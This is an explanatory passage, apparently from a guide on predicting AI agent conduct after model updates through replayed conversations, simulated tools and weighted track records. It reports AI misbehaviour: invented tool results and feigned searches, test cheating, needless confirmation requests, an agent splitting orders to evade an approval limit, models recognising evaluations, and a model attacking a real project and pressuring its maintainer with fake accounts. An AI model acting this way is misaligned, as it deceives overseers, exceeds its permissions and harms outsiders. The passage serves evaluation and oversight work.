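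A track record may survive a change of model better than a breach rate does in one respect. On the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, the task predicted success far better than the choice of model did. A near-perfect record on monthly toner orders therefore mostly shows that toner orders are easy, so the new model will probably handle them well too. Skipped confirmations probably depend more on the model and its prompt, and even a model's working style tends to vary with its release date.

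However, the old traces record 400 real situations in which the agent should have asked for approval, and the manufacturer can replay each one with the new model.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

Williams and colleagues tested this approach on OpenAI's own releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
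2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model apply it. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

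The third step matters because a model update can introduce faults that the old record doesn't contain. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Researchers later audited simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that doing so before release would have revealed the behaviour. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

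OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reported in June that the company had started using the method in its safety reviews.

### Replay compared with the old rate

A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the successor to GPT-5.2. They fixed the replay forecasts before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved, although they had revised the method once after its release. The table gives six of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses:

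| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

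Replay was very accurate about tool results, while a forecast based on GPT-5.2's record would have been less than a third of the actual number of cases. But on calculator hacking, where replay made its largest error, GPT-5.2's rate was off by a factor of only about three.

Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. This is roughly what one would expect, since the old rate is already a good forecast when little has changed.

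The researchers' main test, specified in advance, averaged each method's log loss across the 20 behaviours, and replay did slightly worse. The p-value was 0.6567, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time. An earlier version of the analysis had leaned towards replay, but it contained a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

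That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Replay's forecast for invented facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it added more log loss than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking because invented facts are about nine times as common. Without invented facts, replay would have been ahead overall. The test therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method in general.

The 8 wins out of 11 are also less useful than they look, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. A company can see only where the replay forecast differs from the old rate. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and replay was closer to the truth for four of them. A large predicted change is a reason to investigate, but on this evidence it is about as likely to come from a fault in the replay as from a real change in the model.

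One remedy is to replay the old model as well. In replays, GPT-5.2 produced harassing content 37.6 times per 100,000 responses, although its actual rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's replay rate was 36.5. Compared with 56.0, this looks like a big improvement, but compared with 37.6 it shows almost no change. GPT-5.4's actual rate turned out to be 63.4, so the second reading was much closer. (Scaling every forecast in this way would not have been a reliable improvement. Across the nine kinds of forbidden content, it would have helped about as often as it hurt.)

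Comparing one replay with another predicted well whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues looked at forbidden content across three updates and found 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in 7.

Those 13 cases came from 27 comparisons, so about half of the old rates were off by a factor of 1.5 or more after a single update. Rates could also change direction from one update to the next. Hateful content rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. A buyer who extended the latest trend would have predicted the wrong direction for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

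These results don't show whether outcomes or decisions better predict conduct after an update. Language models graded individual responses to produce both the old rates and the replay forecasts, so the old model's record and the new model's replay both measure decisions. A comparison with outcomes would also need to record, for example, how many users got a correct answer before and after each update.

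The study also excluded business customers' conversations and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from these forecasts. Asking for needless confirmation is the closest of the 20 behaviours to the manufacturer's problem, though it is nearly the opposite fault. This behaviour became less than half as common with GPT-5.4. A model that asks fewer unnecessary questions might also skip more of the necessary ones, but the study didn't measure that.

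### Where the replay forecasts went wrong

A replay forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate is the product of two other ratios:

forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new ones) × (replay on new conversations / actual)

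The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations. The second measures how faithfully the replay reproduces real use.

Suppose the manufacturer's new model will skip 4% of confirmations in practice. A replay on the old agent's orders forecasts 3%, and a later replay on the new agent's own orders gives 2%. Using the old orders multiplied the measured rate by 1.5, while the replay software halved it. The forecast is only 25% too low (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), largely because these two bigger errors partly cancelled out.

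For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the replay software. If it had reproduced real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between how they generated responses and how ChatGPT does, which they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better, but the paper includes no new forecasts to confirm this.

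Rates also changed while the model's name stayed the same. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, although the biggest changes came with new releases. OpenAI updated the system prompt during these periods, so the variation doesn't show that a fixed model's behaviour drifts by itself. Whatever the cause, a buyer may find that a rate measured in the first month of a release is out of date by the third. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

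A buyer without records of its own could start from public ones. The researchers tried WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were also right about which of two models would do better only 64% of the time.

### Replaying an agent that uses tools

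An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot. If the new purchasing model decides to buy something during a replay, the order mustn't reach the supplier. But the model still needs a realistic reply, or it will make its next decision in a situation that could never occur.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could read the original session and look up how tools had responded elsewhere. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, and it had read-only access to online services.

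A third model, based on GPT-5.4, tested realism by judging which of two endings to the same session was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to those in real use. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but didn't score them against its later behaviour, so the method's accuracy across an update to a coding agent is still unknown.

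The manufacturer's logs would help a simulator as long as the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model contacts a supplier that the old agent never used, the simulator has to invent the prices. A replay of orders placed under the $500 rule also leaves out what employees would request if they knew the agent could spend $5,000. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

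### How often models recognise a test

Replay has a clear advantage over most staged tests because it starts from real requests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

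The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about who might be checking or scoring its response. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on traditional misalignment tests. A buyer who compared an old model's record in real use with a new model's score on such tests would be comparing behaviour under very different conditions.

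These figures come from ordinary chat, where a replay can copy the whole conversation exactly. A purchasing agent in a replay might notice that a supplier's website never loads a new page, or that every order number is a year old.

### Differences between versions of Claude

A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare successive models in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions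 in 9 of the 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, software condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added as many as 16 facts to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Another language model simulated the internet.

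With all 16 facts in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the rules of the exercise. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Opus 5.5, a later Claude model, never continued the attack from the same starting point. Models that stopped typically left the earlier hostile actions in place, a fault that a count of attacks would not show.

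These replays put the other models in a position that Mythos 5 had created, and some of them might never have got there by themselves. The researchers therefore also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
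| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |

The attack rate fell by a factor of 200 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, despite the small change in version number. Predictions based on the previous model's rate would have been badly wrong for Mythos 5.1, and also for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose rates rose.

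Traces add information that these rates lack. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a record of zero attacks, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked impractical. That suggests it might attack if the opportunity were better, and the next GPT model in the table did have a higher rate. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common in more capable models. However, the stated reasons were a poor predictor of how the next version would behave. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were also deterred mainly by practical obstacles, but their successors attacked less. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly cited the rules or possible harm, but its successor attacked more.

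The lower rates for newer Claude models may not reflect better conduct in real use. Those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because most of its runs didn't finish the exercise before reaching the limit on how much text the model can process.

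Opus 5.5's observed rate of zero comes from three attempts at each of 100 exercises. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 3% if attempts at the same exercise always had the same outcome.

An update can also improve conduct in one setting and worsen it in another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, in coding work, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, which fits the rise in AISI's exercises. The results for GPT-6 Astra are mixed. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. But in AISI's exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol.

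Part of the explanation may be that Astra recognized the simulation and believed that nobody could be hurt. In 89% of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The tasks were also very different, and ordinary coding work seldom gives a model a reason to attack a stranger. Similarly, replaying the manufacturer's 1,000 past orders could show that a new model handles routine purchases more carefully, but not how it behaves when a supplier's website is down and it can get a part by Friday only by breaking a rule.

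### Changes in skill files

An agent's conduct can change a lot even if its model doesn't. A person can rewrite a skill file in a minute, and some agents edit their own. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis score such edits by their wording, without running the agent.

They use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Subtracting the list for the old file from the list for the new one gives a numerical description of the edit. From edits that already have labels, a linear model learns which pattern of changes goes with a particular trait, in this case a tendency to seek sensitive data. If e stands for a file's list of numbers and w for the learned pattern, then

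trait score = w · (e_after − e_before)

The score is positive if the edit pushes the agent towards the trait and negative if it pushes the agent away. For example, adding an instruction for the purchasing agent to read employees' bank details before comparing prices should get a high positive score.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on each of 68 labelled edits after training it on the other 67. It got the direction right for 62 of them (91.2%), and its ranking of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking by label. With so few edits, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. They also built the score into a system in which a trusted intermediary lets one agent check another's skill updates before the two work together.

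The score describes the text of an edit, so it can't show how strongly a particular model will respond to the new wording. It also needs labelled examples for every trait, and the published test covers only one trait. A manufacturer worried about an agent skipping confirmations would have to collect examples of edits that make an agent more or less likely to ask for them.

A company with a single purchasing agent may find it simpler to save a copy of every skill file and have someone read the changes. If an edit affects only the instructions for returning damaged goods, the company can replay the orders that used that file.

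## Combining the two in a deployment decision

After a model update, a buyer usually has a long record of the old version and at most a few hundred replays or trial runs of the new one. One view is that the buyer should use all of this evidence and decide only how much weight to give each part. The weight on the old record can range from 0, which ignores it, to 1, which treats the new version as if nothing had changed. The buyer can also combine results and traces, giving more weight to whichever better predicts what the buyer cares about.

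Medical researchers have a similar problem when they supplement a small trial with patients from an earlier one. A standard method is the power prior, which multiplies the earlier evidence by a weight between 0 and 1. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism is that the weight is hard to choose.

### Discounting the old record

For failure rates, the method is a small extension of the Beta formula. The buyer multiplies the old failures and successes by a weight δ, then adds the new ones at full value:

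estimated failure rate = (a + δ × old failures + new failures) / (a + b + δ × old runs + new runs)

Suppose the old version of an agent failed in 20 of 10,000 runs and the new one has failed in 4 of 500 replayed or trial runs. The starting values a and b are both 0.5, which adds half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary success. With δ at 0.05, the old record counts as one failure in 500 runs, and the estimated failure rate is 5.5/1,001, or 0.55%.

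| δ | Old runs count as | Estimated failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.23% | 0.15% to 0.33% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.34% | 0.15% to 0.60% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.55% | 0.19% to 1.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90% | 0.27% to 1.9% |

The estimate varies almost fourfold with the weight, so a buyer who reports only one row leaves out most of the uncertainty. The new runs also make the first row hard to defend, because a version that still failed 0.2% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of failing four or more times in 500 runs.

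### Learning the weight from past updates

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the lowest expected log loss. For a failure rate and n old runs, it is approximately

δ = 1 / (2nD + 1)

where D measures the gap between the old failure rate p and the new rate q:

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

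If the rate hasn't changed, D is 0 and δ is 1. If an update raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, the best weight for 10,000 old runs is 0.21. If it raises the rate to 0.8%, the best weight is 0.015, so the 10,000 old runs are worth about 152 new ones. Extending the record to a million old runs would raise that only to about 154.

Nobody knows q when the new version arrives, but earlier updates show how far failure rates tend to move. The loss from a mismatch is proportional to D, so the average D determines which weight does best on average. Suppose that three of the last four updates raised a 0.2% failure rate to 0.3% and the other raised it to 0.8%. The average D is about 0.00095, which gives a δ of 0.05. Without the update that raised the rate to 0.8%, δ would have been 0.21.

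A rough estimate of δ is good enough. Reznik calculates that using twice the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the log loss summed over all later forecasts. But a company shouldn't copy another company's δ, because it depends on the length of the old record. With 1,000 old runs instead of 10,000, the same four updates would give a δ of 0.34. Failure rates from small samples also differ by chance, which can make past updates look more disruptive than they were.

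A buyer with no history of its own could start from public comparisons of successive models. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 versions from six model families the same simple programming tasks, 60 attempts each. In every task, one of the five automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. Predictions of a version's cheating rate were off by an average of 18.3 percentage points when based on its predecessor's rate and 24.4 points when based on the average of the family's other versions, although the difference could be due to chance.

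Some updates made the old version's runs almost useless for predicting the new version's conduct. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of its runs, and the next Claude version, Opus 5, cheated in under 2%. If those were the true rates, the 60 runs of Sonnet 5 provided less information about Opus 5 than a fifth of one Opus 5 run would. But the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 cheated 90% of the time and its successor 87%, so 60 runs of the old version were about as informative as 37 runs of the new one.

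A model family's history can also be a poor guide to its next version. Six GPT versions in a row cheated in 85% to 100% of runs, which would have justified giving the track record a high weight for the next update. The next two versions cheated in 57% and 0% of runs. These tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the jumps may be larger than in ordinary work. But about half of the rates that Williams and colleagues compared in real ChatGPT use also changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after one update.

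A vendor's promise that the new version is better doesn't justify a weight of 1. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that a buyer who reuses their beliefs about the old system can be too optimistic after testing the new one, even if the new one is certainly more reliable.

For example, suppose the old agent was equally likely to have no fault or a fault that ruined 1% of orders, and the update reduces any such fault to 0.2%. After 500 clean trial runs of the new agent, a buyer who started from the same beliefs as for the old agent would expect a failure rate of about 0.007%. The correct figure is about 0.05%, roughly eight times as high, because a 1% fault would almost certainly have shown up in 500 runs, but a 0.2% fault has a 37% chance of staying hidden.

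### Counting the same failure

Adding old and new failures together makes sense only if both were counted the same way. Suppose the 20 old failures were only the ones employees reported, about half the real number, while testers found every failure in the new version. The true old rate would then be 0.4%, and the chance of seeing four or more failures in 500 runs with no change in the agent would rise from 2% to about 14%. Some of the apparent deterioration would come from better inspection.

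Replays and live trials can also measure different things. A replay can show whether the new purchasing model asks for approval before ordering 20 monitors, but not whether the supplier sends the right ones. In a live trial, an employee may notice a wrong quantity and correct it before anyone records a failure. The manufacturer should therefore keep separate estimates for skipped confirmations and wrong orders, each with its own old counts, new counts and δ.

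Even for one kind of failure, a test's result depends on where the test starts. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents working in relay on a computer, with the second continuing from the files the first had left. The second agent broke a policy in 11.5% of live relays, 17.8% of tests from a clean start, and about 11.9% of tests from a saved copy of the first agent's files. The paper also found that announcing a new approval check in the agent's prompt made more runs end early than replays of the old logs had predicted.

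### Rules and overall impressions

A manager can turn the success rate, the breach rate and the trial results into a decision by forming an overall impression or by writing down a rule and applying it. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared these two approaches in a 1954 book, and researchers have continued to test them against each other. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that across 136 studies the rule was almost always at least as accurate as human judgement. In a later preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a meta-analysis of those studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) and puts the share that favoured the human judge at no more than 5%.

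Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, measured the difference for employees and students. They used studies in which the rule had no information that the experts lacked. The table gives average correlations with later results:

| What people were predicting | Rule | Expert's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
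| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If scores follow bell curves, the rule picks the better job performer of two people about 64.5% of the time, and the expert 59%. The gain is useful, but neither method is very reliable. The evidence is also fairly thin, with 25 samples from 17 studies, and the rule's advantage disappeared for two of the five criteria under the strictest correction for overfitting.

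Experts seem to lose accuracy because they focus too much on striking details and weigh the same information differently from one candidate to the next. A formula that applies an expert's own usual weights consistently tends to predict better than the expert, so a company doesn't need a large dataset to benefit from a rule. Neumann et al. (2021) mention equal weights as a simple option, and Kuncel and colleagues suggest averaging weights from several experts.

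A manager who reads a few vivid traces may give them too much weight, as an interviewer may with one odd answer. Suppose the purchasing agent once split a $900 order into two of $450 and explained at length why this didn't break the approval rule. The manager may remember that trace and forget the 388 large orders for which the agent asked permission. Another manager, who read five courteous and careful runs, might conclude the opposite. Reading traces is a good way to discover that the agent splits orders. The next step is to count how often it does so and enter that number in the decision rule.

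A single trace can still be decisive. If a trace shows the agent sending company money to an unknown account, the purchasing department shouldn't average it with 999 good orders. The department can write that exception into the rule beforehand, such as suspending the agent after any payment to an unapproved account.

The hiring research may also be too reassuring about how long a rule stays valid. Kuncel and colleagues respond to the worry about changing circumstances partly by noting that what makes a good manager has stayed much the same for decades. They add that even if circumstances did change, putting an expert's revised weights into the formula would do better than going back to overall impressions. But an agent can change in an afternoon, so the manufacturer should review its rule after every update.

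### Matching the evidence to the decision

To choose between agents, the manufacturer could replay the same few hundred past orders with each candidate. Results should get most of the weight in judging whether an agent will buy the right goods, since adding traces to past outcomes cut prediction errors by only 4% to 12% in Guo and colleagues' benchmark study. As with hiring tests, the breach rate adds the most information when it isn't closely related to the success rate. A workable rule would be to reject any agent that skips more than 2% of confirmations, then choose the remaining agent with the best results.

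Raising the spending limit from $500 to $5,000 would let the agent place orders between those amounts without permission, so its 12 skipped confirmations mainly bear on whether it would respect the new limit. How much the company would lose by dropping the permission requirement for these orders depends on how often employees stopped or changed an order when the agent did ask. The traces show those interventions, while the track record may show only that the final order was correct.

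Suppose that all 388 approval requests were for less than $5,000, and that employees corrected 20 of them, preventing an average loss of $900 each time. At that rate, corrections prevent $36,000 in losses a year, from 40 corrections. If each request takes $10 of an employee's time, the approvals cost $7,760 a year, so the company should keep them. If all 20 corrections were on orders above $2,000, the company could raise the limit to $2,000 and lose very little.

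Neither count helps much with rare disasters. For those, the manufacturer needs limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as a monthly cap on its total spending.

The manufacturer might also add software that refuses unapproved orders above the new limit and lets the agent try again. The agent's existing logs can't show what it does after a refusal, because it has never had an order refused. Zhao, Xu and colleagues studied this kind of change with 7,200 logged runs of an agent on simulated computer tasks. They decided in advance to approve a new check only if they could be confident that at most 25% of runs would cause harm and at least 37% would succeed.

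For one version of the check, the researchers could only place the rate of harm between 10% and 45% of runs from the logs alone. They then reran only the runs that the check would have interrupted, starting each from a state saved just before the interruption. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% found in live runs, and they approved the check. They rejected another version, which had an estimated rate of 27.9% and a live rate of 28.8%. Live tests led to the same two decisions, but relying on them would have taken about twice as many calls to the agent. To use this method, the manufacturer would have to start saving the state of each order before the agent commits money.

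Re-approval after a model update needs more new evidence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave the inputs from 99 logged runs to the old model, which reproduced every run, and to a new model, which reproduced none. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent at every model change until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers, which amounts to a δ of 0. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) is less strict. After a material change, it recommends collecting new evidence about the model's outputs but keeping task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the work.

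*When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (2026) found that old estimates of which actions work best often remained useful after further training changed the agent, and that refreshing only the doubtful estimates led to choices almost as good as refreshing them all. The study concerns continually trained agents, though, and a vendor that swaps in a different model may change the agent much more.

For confirmations, the manufacturer can largely avoid arguing over δ by replaying all 400 decisions. If the new model skipped 30 of them, the estimated breach rate would be between 6.8% and 7.6% for any δ up to 0.2. The weight matters more for wrong orders, because the manufacturer can collect evidence about those only as real orders come in.

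### Who chooses the weight

Critics object that a weight chosen by judgement only hides the disagreement. A purchasing director who wants the new agent can pick a high δ, and the result will look like a calculation. Zhao, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a company using their method could also choose its definition of loss or its margin of error to favour approval. Their safeguard is to declare the definitions and the decision rule before seeing any results. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks companies to justify any borrowing of outside data and to set explicit criteria for success (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*).

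Another safeguard is to report the weight at which the decision changes. *NP-LEAP* (2026) notes that such "tipping point" analyses have become common in submissions to regulators. Suppose the company in the worked example will approve the new version only if its estimated failure rate is below 0.5%. The tipping point is then a δ of about 0.067, so the director and the sceptic disagree about whether 10,000 old runs are worth more or less than about 670 new ones. The four past updates gave a δ of 0.05, which is below the tipping point and so counts slightly against the director.

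If they still can't agree on a weight, they can agree on a range and use its least favourable value. With δ anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the highest estimate is 0.70%, so the company would not approve the new version yet. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to safety-critical software.

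The critics are right that choosing a weight doesn't settle what should count as a failure, or whether breaking a rule matters when the purchase turns out well. But a disagreement about δ matters less as new runs come in. If the trial grew to 2,000 runs with 16 failures, approval would require a δ above 0.22, more than four times what past updates support. If those 2,000 runs had only 5 failures, the estimate would be between 0.21% and 0.27% at every weight, and the director and the sceptic could both approve.
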